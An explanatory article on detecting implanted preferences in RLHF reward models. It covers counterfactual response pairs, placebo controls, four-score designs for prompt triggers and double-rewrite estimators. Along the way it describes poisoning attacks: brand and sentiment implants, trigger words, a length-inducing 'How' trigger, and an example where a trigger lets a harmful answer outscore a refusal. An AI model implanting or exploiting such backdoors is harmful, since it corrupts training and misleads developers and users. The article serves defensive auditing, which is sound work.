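# Counterfactual response pairs for detecting implanted preferences in reward models

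## What is a counterfactual response pair?

A counterfactual response pair consists of two responses to the same prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what to bring to a picnic. One response recommends sandwiches, fruit and cold drinks, and the other is identical except that it says "cold Coca-Cola" instead of "cold drinks". Suppose also that a reward model, which gives responses numerical scores, gives 1.8 to the response without the brand and 2.6 to the response with it. The reward difference for this pair is 0.8, and the change of drink must account for it because the rest of the text is the same.

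Developers use reward models to decide which answers a language model should learn to give. Someone who tampers with a reward model's training data can make it favour a product, an opinion, a particular phrase or longer answers, and the language model may then learn the same preference. An auditor who can see only the reward model's scores can look for such a preference by scoring many pairs of responses, where one response in each pair has the suspected feature and the other doesn't. Interpreting the result is harder, because reward models that nobody has tampered with also react to brands, phrases and length.

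### Reward models and policies

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides this technique into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can respond to a user's questions. They then collect preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses and a label from a human annotator or another AI model marking the better response, and train a reward model on them. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is usually a language model too, with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a single number.

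The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical treatment of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each item a hidden positive strength and sets the chance that item i beats item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). If each strength is the exponential of a score r, this becomes

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

where x is the prompt, a and b are the two responses, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. For the picnic answers, 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) is about 0.69, so the reward model predicts that a judge would choose the answer with the brand 69% of the time. A difference of zero would mean 50%, and a difference of 2 about 88%.

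Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. The loss on this pair would be 0.37 if the annotator had chosen the answer with the brand, and 1.17 if they had chosen the other one. In the second case, the training step would push the brand answer's score down relative to the other answer's. The calculation doesn't include the annotator's reason for the choice. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) treats this as a basic weakness of the method, because if the better answers in a dataset happen to share some irrelevant feature, the reward model can learn to reward that feature along with the quality.

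The policy is the language model that developers train or select against the reward model. One common way to train it is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that raises the expected score while a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. A simpler method, best-of-N, samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. In one of Lambert's examples, four responses to a prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the first is kept. Lambert uses "best-of-N" only for selection at the moment of answering, and "rejection sampling" when developers go on to fine-tune the policy on the selected responses. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, call this fine-tuning procedure best-of-N as well; they sampled 32 responses per prompt and repeated the cycle three times.

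A preference in the reward model affects the policy whenever it changes which response scores highest. With a bonus of 0.8, a response with the brand beats any rival that would otherwise have led by less than 0.8. The effect grows with the number of samples, since a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer that also has the rewarded feature. Hahm and colleagues trained a policy to use the word "AI" mainly in its better answers, then trained a reward model on comparisons between that policy's responses. As the number of samples rose from 1 to 16, the share of selected responses containing the word rose from 20% to 60%. Under PPO, it approached 100%.

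### Mean reward difference and win rate

A single pair is weak evidence, so a probe uses many pairs and summarises their scores in two ways. The mean reward difference is the score with the feature minus the score without it, averaged over all pairs. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the response with the feature scores higher. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) call the win rate "skew" in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. A reward model with no preference for or against the feature should have a mean difference near zero and a win rate near 50%.

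The two can point in opposite directions. Here are five fictitious pairs, the first of them the picnic pair:

| Prompt about | Score with brand | Score without brand | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a picnic | 2.6 | 1.8 | +0.8 |
| a film night | 1.4 | 1.3 | +0.1 |
| a birthday party | 3.1 | 2.9 | +0.2 |
| a road trip | 0.7 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| a diet for diabetes | 0.2 | 2.4 | −2.2 |
| **Mean** | **1.6** | **1.8** | **−0.2** |

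The version with the brand scores higher in four of the five pairs, a win rate of 80%, yet the mean difference is negative, because recommending a sugary drink to someone with diabetes lowers that answer's score by more than the brand raises the other four combined. Reversing every sign gives a win rate of 20% and a mean of +0.2, a case of more interest to an auditor. An implanted preference that takes effect on only a few prompts could look like this, and anyone reading only the win rate would conclude that the reward model penalizes the brand. It is useful to look at the individual differences too, since neither the win rate nor the mean shows how they are distributed.

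Hahm and colleagues report both figures for their reward model. They took 1,000 fresh prompts and had a language model write two answers to each, similar in content, one with the word "AI" and one without. The answers with the word scored 5.84 on average against 5.23, and they scored higher in 76.9% of the pairs. (Putting the mean difference of 0.61 through the Bradley–Terry formula gives only 65%. The win rate is a different quantity because it counts even a lead of 0.01 as a full win.) They also ran a paired test on GPT-4.1, the model that had supplied the preference labels, and it chose the version *without* the word in 79.4% of cases. The reward model had acquired a preference that its labeller did not have, because answers containing the word tended to be better in the training data.

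### Comparing reward models with different score scales

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change its predictions. A score of 2.6 therefore means nothing by itself. The added constant can also differ between prompts, because training only compares responses to the same prompt. Scores could be higher on picnic questions than on tax questions without affecting the loss. Subtracting one score in a pair from the other removes this arbitrary constant.

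Subtracting one reward score from another does not remove the model's scale. In theory, the sigmoid form fixes the unit. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) explains that this form assumes a logistic distribution with a scale parameter of 1, so a difference of 0.8 means a 69% chance that a judge prefers the higher-scoring response, whichever reward model produced the scores. In practice, this holds only if the predicted percentages match how often judges choose each response, which training does not guarantee. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step before reading reward scores as probabilities. Developers may also rescale the output for convenience. Multiplying every score by ten changes no rankings or best-of-N choices, but it turns a difference of 0.8 into one of 8.

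The usual remedy is to divide the mean difference by the spread of the scores. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses Cohen's d, the mean difference in standard deviations, to compare several reward models. Suppose ordinary answers to the picnic question have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the first reward model. The brand then raises the score by 1.6 standard deviations. On a second reward model, the brand adds 4.0 points, but ordinary answers have a standard deviation of 10, so the increase is only 0.4 standard deviations. The second model has the larger raw difference but a much weaker preference, at least for best-of-N, where an answer has to beat other answers to the same question.

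So the spread should ideally be measured across several responses to each prompt and then averaged over prompts, not calculated from scores pooled across unrelated questions. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly standardises Bradley–Terry scores for software-engineering agents within each task, because the fitted scores have no shared scale across tasks.

Dividing by the spread is unreliable when the sample is tiny. The default bias probes in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, use one to three pairs. For confident wording, two pairs gave a Cohen's d of −2.08 on one reward model and +2.40 on another. Repetition had only one pair, so there was no spread and the value was infinite for both models. According to the library's documentation, the infinite values are artefacts and the others indicate only direction. The win rate avoids the scaling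 problem because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

### Implanted preferences and natural sensitivity

A reward model has an implanted preference when someone has deliberately made it favor some feature, usually through its training data. Natural sensitivity is how a reward model reacts to a feature when nobody has tampered with the model. The two differ only in origin, so a score difference of 0.8 for a brand is not enough to tell which one is present.

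Natural sensitivity is common. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published evidence that state-of-the-art reward models react to overconfident wording, agreement with the user, the position of an answer and redundant whitespace. Some of this sensitivity comes from the annotators. In a sample of 2,500 preference pairs from a widely used training set, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of the two responses had a list-like structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model that learns to favour lists from such data has learned a real regularity, and this is correct up to a point, since people often do like lists. Attempts to remove a bias can also leave a model with a different one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that an older reward model favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated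 the data against wordiness, penalised them.

Ordinary quality checks don't distinguish the two cases either, because a poisoned reward model can keep its usual accuracy on clean preference data. The alternative is to test directly for features that a tamperer might plausibly choose. Four such features recur in research on poisoned preference data, and each needs a different kind of pair.

- *A trigger phrase.* Here a word or phrase switches the preference on. If it sits in the response, an ordinary pair will do. In several known attacks it sits in the prompt, and then the two scores belong to different prompts, whose levels Bradley–Terry training leaves arbitrary. The auditor has to take the reward difference between the same two responses under both prompts and see whether it changes.
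- *Mention of an entity.* The picnic pair is of this type: one response names a company, person or group and the other does not.
- *Sentiment towards an entity.* Both responses name the entity, one favourably and one unfavourably. Baumgärtner and colleagues implanted preferences of this sort for Coca Cola, Pfizer, refugees and three other targets, in a positive or a negative sentiment. A probe that uses only neutral mentions could understate such a preference.
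- *Extra length.* One response makes the same points in more words. This is harder than it sounds. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, a short sentence on the benefits of exercise grows into a long one, and along the way it acquires cortisol levels and a recommendation of thirty minutes a day.

### Why unrelated responses are not enough

A method that takes less effort than writing pairs is to compare the average scores of existing responses with and without the feature. Reber and colleagues call this the naive method. The difference can be misleading because features tend to occur together. Answers that mention Coca-Cola will mostly respond to questions about food, parties or the stock market, and they may be chattier or more commercial in tone than the rest. Reber and colleagues give the example of a set of film reviews in which the very negative ones also have more typos and sloppier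 formatting. A reward model that penalizes typos and ignores sentiment would then appear to reward positive sentiment. A larger collection does not help, because the estimate converges on the wrong value.

They tested this on a case where the right answer was nearly certain in advance. They replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, which also takes in a text and returns a number, but whose output should depend on sentiment and hardly at all on length. They sorted film reviews into long and short, positive and negative, and drew samples of constant size in which length and positive sentiment were increasingly correlated. The naive estimate of the effect of length changed strongly with the mix of reviews, although the classifier stayed the same. Estimates from rewritten pairs remained near zero. On actual reward models, the naive method also gave much larger effects for length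 than their corrected paired method did, and they suggest that much of the reported "length bias" may be an artefact of naive comparisons.

The quantity a probe is after is what statisticians call an average treatment effect:

E[ r(X, Y(1)) − r(X, Y(0)) ]

Here X is a prompt, Y(1) is the response with the feature, Y(0) is the same response without it, and E is the average over prompts and responses. Such pairs are hard to obtain because a dataset almost never contains the same response both with and without the brand. Someone has to write the missing version, and any other change they make will also count towards the reward difference.

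## How is a matched pair built?

A short program can write the missing version of a response by inserting, deleting or replacing a string, which leaves every other character unchanged. If the edit needs judgement, such as turning praise of a company into criticism, a person or a language model has to rewrite the text. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used language models in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. Most of their instructions to the rewriter were to preserve the response's length, style and tone, and even its mistakes and harmful content, unless the edit made a change unavoidable. They also adapted the instructions to the feature being tested. When they tested invented details, for example, the rewriter had to keep refusals as refusals.

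### Trigger phrases in the response

A fixed string is the easiest feature to edit, because a program can do it. Suppose an auditor suspects the made-up phrase "velmora quint". The pair is then:

- *Without:* Bring sandwiches, fruit and cold drinks.
- *With:* Bring sandwiches, fruit and cold drinks. velmora quint

The auditor should put the string at the beginning of some responses and in the middle or at the end of others, since the preference may depend on where the string appears. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) describes reward models with implanted triggers, which were single words or whole sentences placed in front of the text. An auditor who tested strings only at the end could have missed them. If the suspected phrase appears in ordinary responses, the auditor can also delete it and see whether the score falls.

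The reward difference for this pair mixes two things, the reaction to "velmora quint" and the reaction to any nonsense at the end of an answer. A placebo edit separates them. It has the same form as the suspected edit but uses a feature that nobody is thought to have implanted, in this case a random string such as "torvane blisk". Suppose the plain response scores 1.8, the suspected string brings it down to 1.5, and the random string brings it down to 0.9. Without the placebo, the auditor would see a difference of −0.3 and conclude that the reward model mildly dislikes the phrase. In fact it dislikes nonsense, and "velmora quint" makes up for two thirds of the penalty. Writing s for the suspected string and p for the placebo:

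[r(x, y + s) − r(x, y)] − [r(x, y + p) − r(x, y)] = r(x, y + s) − r(x, y + p)

This comes to 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6. The plain response's score cancels out, but it is worth keeping because it shows whether the strings raised or lowered the score. Wang and colleagues found a reward model that often favoured redundant whitespace, so a meaningless edit can raise the score without being a trigger.

The placebo has to match the suspected string in length and rarity. Length here means the number of tokens, the words or word fragments into which a language model splits text. An ordinary phrase like "have fun" would be a poor placebo for "velmora quint", since the comparison would mostly show that the reward model can tell English from gibberish. Any single random string may also have quirks of its own, so it is better to use a few dozen. (Their spread also helps in deciding how large a difference should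 count as suspicious.)

### Entities

For an entity, the auditor needs three versions of the response: one without a name, one with the suspected name and one with a comparable name. Here are fictitious scores for the picnic answer from two reward models:

| Version | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| "cold drinks" | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| "cold Coca-Cola" | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| "cold Pepsi" | 2.5 | 1.9 |

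Reward models A and B both have a reward difference of 0.8 for Coca-Cola. Model A adds almost as much for Pepsi, so it probably rewards specific suggestions in general. Model B adds 0.1 for Pepsi, so the remaining 0.7 is particular to Coca-Cola.

A good placebo company sells similar products to the company being tested, is about as well known, and can replace it in the sentence without making the sentence false. For example, replacing Coca-Cola with Pepsi in "Coca-Cola has its headquarters in Atlanta" introduces an error, and a reward model that penalises the error would appear to favour Coca-Cola. As with random strings, using several companies is better than using one.

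Swapping one name for another keeps the length and grammar nearly constant, but it can't detect a preference that covers both names, such as an implanted liking for branded soft drinks in general. To detect that, the auditor has to add and remove the mention, which is harder to do cleanly. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini add or remove a described behaviour in a sample of 50 response pairs. Two models then graded the rewrites from 1 to 10 for making only the intended change. When the rewriter was given a plain instruction, GPT-5-mini's grades averaged 9.38 for additions and 7.97 for removals. Removal is probably harder because the rest of the text may refer back to what was removed. The average for removals rose to 9.32 when a language model first picked out the exact words that expressed the behaviour and passed them to the rewriter, although this procedure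 also dropped cases where the behaviour didn't clearly distinguish the two responses.

One of their examples shows that adding a behaviour can also change other parts of a response. The prompt was "Why are waves always on land?", and the behaviour was inviting the user to say which type of wave they meant. Adding the invitation to a poor response raised its score by 2.47, while removing it from a better response lowered the score by only 0.31. But the poor response had ended with a stray question about whether there are water waves on the moon, which the rewriter replaced with the invitation. The 2.47 therefore includes any effect of removing that question.

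### Sentiment

For sentiment, the auditor reverses the judgement:

- *Favourable:* Coca-Cola is a refreshing choice for a picnic.
- *Unfavourable:* Coca-Cola is a sickly choice for a picnic.

Many reward models may prefer cheerful answers in general, so a placebo pair makes the same reversal about another company. If the favourable version scores 0.9 higher than the critical one for Coca-Cola and 0.8 higher for Pepsi, only 0.1 of the difference is specific to Coca-Cola. A neutral third version ("Coca-Cola is a common choice for a picnic") shows whether the reward model rewards the praise or penalises the criticism.

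Matched pairs work better with matters of taste than with matters of fact. Reversing "Coca-Cola contains a lot of sugar" makes it false, and a reward model should score false statements lower.

Checking whether a rewritten sentence is favourable or unfavourable also takes more than a word search. Baumgärtner and colleagues used a language model to label mentions of an entity as positive, negative or neutral, and when they checked 480 of its labels by hand, 90.2% were right. Labelling errors in a probe pull the measured difference towards zero. If a tenth of the pairs had their favourable and unfavourable versions swapped, a true difference of 1.0 would come out as 0.8.

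### Length

For length, the picnic pair could be:

- *Short:* Bring sandwiches, fruit and cold drinks.
- *Long:* For your picnic, it would be a good idea to bring along some sandwiches, some fruit and also some drinks that are cold.

The second version is nearly four times as long and makes the same recommendations. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) produced such pairs on a large scale in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. They had GPT-4o-mini insert filler, use more words than necessary, repeat sentences, paraphrase, or change the format. To check that the length had changed, they divided responses into five length bands and looked up the band of each new version. A separate classifier judged whether the content was the same. Leaving out the format changes would be safer for a probe, since a reward model may react to a list whatever its length.

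Another way to build a pair is to shorten a long response. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) did this with fixed rules instead of a language model, deleting repeated sentences, redundant summaries and stock phrases. In programming answers, they shortened only the prose around the code. They acknowledge that these edits may still occasionally remove something useful.

The placebo for length is neutral padding, which, unlike the other placebos, necessarily changes the length. It tests whether extra words alone raise the score. If answers with extra advice score higher and answers with an equal amount of filler don't, the reward model is responding to the advice. If filler, repetition and roundabout phrasing all raise the score by a similar amount, length is the most likely explanation. A paraphrase of the same length is also useful because it measures the effect of rewriting alone.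 Neutral padding is also a good control for other edits that lengthen a response, such as adding a sentence about a company.

### Triggers in the prompt

Testing for a trigger in the user's message requires a different design. In one *RLHFPoison* (2023) experiment, the trigger was the word "How" and the intended effect was a longer answer. The policy's longer-answer ratio was 70.15% on prompts with the word and 54.37% on prompts without it.

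The difficulty is the arbitrary constant that Bradley–Terry training leaves in the scores for each prompt, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes as c(x). Let x be the plain prompt and x′ the same prompt with the trigger, and write each score as r(x, y) = s(x, y) + c(x), where s is the part that matters for comparing responses. Scoring one response under both prompts then gives

r(x′, y) − r(x, y) = s(x′, y) − s(x, y) + c(x′) − c(x)

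and the preference data do not determine the last two terms. The remedy is to score two responses, a and b, under both prompts:

[r(x′, a) − r(x′, b)] − [r(x, a) − r(x, b)]

In the first bracket c(x′) cancels, and in the second c(x) does. The quantity that remains, called the interaction, is the amount by which the trigger changes the lead of a over b. Suppose a is a harmful answer and b is a refusal:

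| | Harmful answer | Refusal | Lead of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without trigger | −2 | 3 | −5 |
| With trigger | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The interaction is 1 − (−5) = 6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that a judge prefers the harmful answer rises from 0.7% to 73%.

The four scores show that the trigger moved the gap between the harmful answer and the refusal by 6 points, but not whether it made the harmful answer more attractive or the refusal less so. In the table, the harmful answer's score rises by 3 and the refusal's falls by 3. If both scores in the bottom row were 3 points higher, the reward model would make the same predictions, but the changes would be +6 and 0. If both were 3 points lower, the changes would be 0 and −6.

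The interaction also depends on which responses are used as a and b. They have to differ in the behaviour that the trigger is supposed to cause, because two refusals would probably give a value near zero even on a badly poisoned reward model. For the "How" attack, this means pairing a long answer with a short one.

A large interaction can also have a cause other than an implanted preference. If the addition to the prompt is "I am a pharmacist", a technical answer may now be the better one. The placebo is a random string at the same place in the prompt, scored with the same two responses. Deleting a common word like "How" breaks the question, so "How do I keep drinks cold?" has to be reworded, for example as "What is the best way to keep drinks cold?" The placebo is then a rewording of similar size that avoids some other common word.

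The constant c(x) is not always arbitrary. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the theory does not limit comparisons to a single prompt, and comparisons across prompts can improve the annotations. Such comparisons would fix the constants of different prompts relative to one another. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that chains of comparisons must connect all the items, so scores from two domains that are never compared in the training data have no common zero. An auditor who sees only scores will rarely know which comparisons the developers used, but the four-score design works whether or not they compared responses across prompts.

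### Identity statements and prefix bias

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, measured how reward models react to one short sentence of context, such as "I am a woman", "I am a man", or a similar statement for black, white or hispanic. They put the sentence in front of the *response*, although it reads like something a user would write in a question. Both versions then answer the same prompt, so the constant doesn't affect the comparison. Their reward models read both responses in one text, once in each order, and the difference between the two scores decides which response wins.

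They trained the reward models on two sources of preference data: Reddit advice threads, where upvotes show which comment people preferred, and a dataset of machine-written responses from Anthropic. Their first measure, auto-influence, compares a response with itself under two different prefixes. It is the win rate minus 0.5, so zero means no preference. For a reward model trained on legal advice from Reddit, the win rates were:

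| Comparison | Win rate of the first version |
|---|---|
| "I am a woman" against no prefix | 98.8% |
| "I am a man" against no prefix | 93.0% |
| "I am a woman" against "I am a man" | 90.5% |

The 98.8% win rate in the first row looks like an overwhelming preference for women. But the second row, which is in effect a placebo, has a win rate of 93.0%, so the reward model favors almost any statement of this sort. Comparing the two edits directly gives 90.5%, a much stronger preference for women than the gap of about 6 points between the rows suggests. Win rates near 100% leave little room to show a difference, so the suspected edit should be compared directly with the placebo.

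With Anthropic's data, the version without a prefix instead beat both statements. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a personal statement looks out of place in a machine-written response. An auditor who compared "I am a woman" only with no prefix would have found a strong preference for the statement in one reward model and a preference against it in the other, even though the woman's version did at least as well as the man's in both.

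The second measure, cross-influence, is the change in accuracy when the better and the worse response are given different prefixes. It tests whether a prefix can outweigh a real difference in quality, which auto-influence can't show because its two texts are otherwise identical. The legal-advice model was right 79.05% of the time without prefixes. Adding "I am a woman" to the start of only the worse response lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, while adding it to only the better response raised accuracy by 9. When both responses had the same prefix, accuracy changed by less than half a point, so the sentence did not make the reward model less accurate in general. In the worst case, on questions about human resources, accuracy fell to 47.08%, which is below chance.

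These preferences can arise without tampering. Before reward training, the underlying language models had different preferences. One strongly favoured "white" over "hispanic", and another did the opposite. After training on the Reddit data, they all favoured "woman" among the gender prefixes. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the preferences come mostly from the datasets. An auditor would need the four-score design to test the same statements in the question, where users would write them.

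### Checking the pairs

An edit can fail without anyone noticing, so the pairs need checking before the reward model scores them. The most basic check is that the feature is present in one version and absent from the other. Wang and colleagues used the original response as the version without the feature, to save money, and then measured how often it actually lacked the feature. The closing phrase "Hope this helps!" appeared in none of the originals and 99.7% of the rewrites, but long, multi-sentence bullet points appeared in 29.7% of the originals and only 77.3% of the rewrites. That is a difference of 47.6 percentage points instead of 100, so if bullet points of this kind always have the same effect on the score, the measured effect would be slightly less than half the true one.

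The next check limits how much else may change. Liu and colleagues rejected an edited response if it shared less than 55% of its tokens with the original, or less than 75% for code and 85% for mathematics. Mathematics edits also had to keep every number. Baumgärtner and colleagues discarded rewrites more than 1.5 times as long as the original. That limit would be loose for a probe of brand mentions, since a 100-word answer could gain 50 words when a name swap shouldn't need more than a word or two.

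Word overlap is a poor test of meaning. "The mushroom is not safe to eat" shares nearly all its words with "The mushroom is safe to eat". Checking fluency and meaning therefore requires a reader, and most researchers use a language model. Wang and colleagues asked one to grade each pair from 1 to 10, where 10 meant that the edit had changed only the feature. They also showed a model some pairs without naming the feature and asked it to guess the difference. A second model then compared the guess with the true answer, and in the vast majority of cases the two were essentially the same. A guess like "the second response is more formal" would reveal an off-target change that nobody had thought to look for. The fluency requirement doesn't apply to nonsense strings, which need a matched placebo instead.

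A person should read a random sample of the pairs, because automatic checks can miss faults. The content classifier that Kim and colleagues used removed fewer than 1% of their 474,000 length pairs, which could mean either that the edits were very good or that the classifier was lenient. If a sample of 200 pairs contains no faults, the true fault rate is probably below 1.5%. The auditor should also report how many pairs the checks removed, because the remaining pairs may come mostly from responses that are easy to edit, and those may not be typical. Even in pairs that pass, rewriting can introduce small differences, so some researchers rewrite both versions or use several rewriting models.

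The prompts must come from situations where the feature would matter. Wang and colleagues tested whether one reward model preferred lists and found no preference on 512 prompts from a broad mixture. On 64 requests for how-to guides, the same model strongly preferred lists. Similarly, a test for a preference for a soft-drink brand should include questions about picnics and parties, because a test made up mostly of tax questions could miss the preference.

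## How do imperfect rewrites distort the reward difference?

String replacement can change Coca-Cola to Pepsi, but it can't turn an enthusiastic film review into a hostile one, because the enthusiasm is spread across the adjectives, the choice of scenes, the jokes and the closing recommendation. Helpfulness, formality and complexity also run through a whole response. A language model has to rewrite such responses, and it usually changes things besides the feature as well. These are called off-target changes.

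Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rewrite film reviews, changing only the sentiment. One reviewer had given a film 2 points and called it "without a doubt the worst movie". GPT-4o changed "worst" to "best" but kept the 2, so the new review contradicts itself, and a reward model might give it a lower score for that. GPT-4o also corrected typos in nearly every text that had them, whichever feature it was supposed to change.

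Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured the size of such side effects in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They asked language models to change a text's reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary range or length, and measured all four properties before and after with fixed formulas. Each rewrite was a movement in a four-dimensional space, with one part along the requested direction and one part perpendicular to it. In the median rewrite by Llama-3.3-70B, which did best on this measure, the perpendicular part was 0.72 times as long as the whole movement. By Pythagoras, the requested part was about 0.7 times as long, so the text moved roughly as far in unrequested directions as in the requested one. When asked only for text that was harder to read, the model also made the text more formal. Telling a smaller model not to change anything else did not solve the problem.

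Most of these requests involved three properties at once, so they were harder than a typical probe edit, and newer models may do better. Side effects on tone can be harder to notice than a change in length. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (2025) reports that when Llama 3 8B edited texts to be more humorous, the edited version was more offensive than a control in 99% of comparisons.

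### The naive, single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimators

Reber and colleagues call their correction RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator). It estimates the average treatment effect, and they compare it with two simpler estimators.

The naive method compares the average scores of existing responses with and without the feature. The single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimators rewrite each of these responses, adding the feature if it is missing and removing it if it is present. Let r(y) be the score of response y, leaving out the prompt for brevity. Re(y, 1) is a rewrite of y that has the feature, and Re(y, 0) is a rewrite that lacks it.

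| Estimator | Original has the feature | Original lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | r(y) − r(Re(y, 0)) | r(Re(y, 1)) − r(y) |
| Double rewrite | r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0)) | r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) |

The single-rewrite method compares the original response with its rewrite. The double-rewrite method sends the rewrite back to the language model, which restores the feature to its original state, and then compares the two rewrites without using the original's score.

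Averaging the middle column gives the effect on responses that already had the feature (the average treatment effect on the treated), and averaging the right-hand column gives the effect on those that didn't (the average treatment effect on the untreated). The overall effect is the mean of the two, weighted by the number of responses of each kind. The two effects can differ, since removing praise from a warm review may lower the reward more than adding praise to a cold one raises it. An auditor who worries that training will make a model mention a brand in answers that otherwise wouldn't should look mainly at the effect on the untreated.

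### Why the errors cancel

The argument divides the properties of a response into three groups. There is the feature w, which is 1 or 0. There are properties z that the rewriter never touches, such as the topic or the language. And there are properties that the rewriter may change, such as spelling, which Reber and colleagues write as ξ. Suppose that the score is a sum:

r = f(w, z) + g(ξ)

Take a response that has the feature, and let v be its own spelling, formatting and so on. The first rewrite replaces v with ξ′, and the second replaces ξ′ with ξ″. The single-rewrite difference is then

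[f(1, z) − f(0, z)] + [g(v) − g(ξ′)]

and the double-rewrite difference is

[f(1, z) − f(0, z)] + [g(ξ″) − g(ξ′)]

The first bracket is the effect of the feature, which the auditor wants to measure. In the single rewrite, the second bracket compares the original's spelling with the rewriter's. If the rewriter usually improves the spelling, this bracket is negative on average, and more data will not remove this bias. In the double rewrite, both terms of the second bracket come from the rewriter, so the bracket averages zero if they have the same expected value. An individual pair can still be wrong in either direction, and the estimate may well be noisier because each pair contains two random rewrites.

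For a response that lacks the feature, the single rewrite's error has the opposite sign, g(ξ′) − g(v), because the rewrite is the version with the feature. So if half the responses in a sample have the feature and both halves are equally sloppy, even the single rewrite's errors cancel. They remain if one half is sloppier than the other, or if all the edits go in one direction. For example, an auditor might have a language model add praise for a brand to ordinary responses. If the rewriter's general polish raises the reward by 0.5 points, the auditor will measure a reward difference of 0.5 even if the brand has no effect on the reward.

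The proof rests on two assumptions:

1. The off-target changes come from the same distribution whether the rewriter adds the feature or removes it. GPT-4o need not fix every typo, but it must be equally likely to fix one in both directions.
2. The score is additive, as in the formula above. Good spelling must be worth the same in a response with the feature as in one without it.

Under these assumptions, and with bounded scores and independently sampled responses of both kinds, the theorem proves that the double-rewrite estimates of all three effects are unbiased (right on average) and that their typical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Reber and colleagues present the theorem as showing only that imperfect rewrites *can* give a correct estimate, which was not obvious beforehand. An auditor cannot use it to determine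 whether a particular rewriter and reward model satisfy the assumptions. The derivation needs only a slightly weaker version of the first assumption, in which the average of g has to match but not the whole distribution.

Some indirect evidence supports treating the two rewrites as alike. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), language models paraphrased human-written texts 15 times in a row, and the texts settled into a small set of recurring versions instead of drifting further and further away. A second rewrite is therefore likely to resemble the first in style, although plain paraphrasing has no direction and so can't test the first assumption.

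We can estimate the size of the off-target effect by scoring the originals as well. An original and its double rewrite have the same state of the feature, so their scores would have the same distribution if nothing else had changed. Reber and colleagues compared these distributions for sentiment on a public set of dialogues and found that they visibly differed. For responses that have the feature, r(y) − r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) equals the single-rewrite difference minus the double-rewrite difference, so reporting both shows how much the correction changes the estimate.

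### Tests with a known answer

To find out whether the correction works, Reber and colleagues needed a feature whose true effect they knew. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make no difference to a reward model. Then they put typos into the reviews, but only into those that started with a vowel. GPT-4o rewrote each review to start with the other kind of letter, and then rewrote it back. Two of the reviews received these scores:

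| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, typos in 30% of words | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

The first review opened with "It wsa great to see smoe". GPT-4o removed the "It", as required, but also corrected the spelling. The second rewrite restored the "It" but not the typos. The single-rewrite difference is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which makes it look as if the reward model heavily penalizes an opening vowel. The double-rewrite difference is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

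The second review began with "My girlfriend", which GPT-4o changed to "An ex-girlfriend" and then to "My ex-girlfriend". Both rewrites contain "ex-girlfriend", so this off-target change is on both sides of the double-rewrite comparison. For this review, the single-rewrite difference is 0 and the double-rewrite difference is −0.1. Averaged over the two reviews, they are −1.0 and −0.05.

The full experiment had the same outcome. As the share of misspelled words rose, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. The double-rewrite method can work even when the rewriter leaves typos uncorrected. In both rewrites of one review, GPT-4o rewrote the first sentence and left the rest full of errors. The original scored 0.0520 and the two rewrites scored 0.0618 and 0.0620 (on a different reward model with a smaller scale). Comparing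 the rewrites with each other removed nearly all of the spurious difference because both contained the same remaining typos.

In their test of length on a sentiment classifier, the single and double rewrites both gave values near zero. But the single-rewrite estimate became steadily more negative as long reviews became more likely to be positive, up to a final sample in which every long review was positive and every short one negative. The double-rewrite estimate did not change. This is weaker evidence than the vowel test about the exact value, since length might slightly affect the classifier's scores, but it is good evidence about stability, because the classifier was the same throughout.

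A further experiment estimated the effect of helpfulness on the scores of the reward model ArmoRM, using 5,148 responses in which complexity and helpfulness were increasingly correlated. The true effect is unknown, but it should be positive and constant. The naive estimate grew with the correlation, while the double-rewrite estimate was the steadiest of the three estimates.

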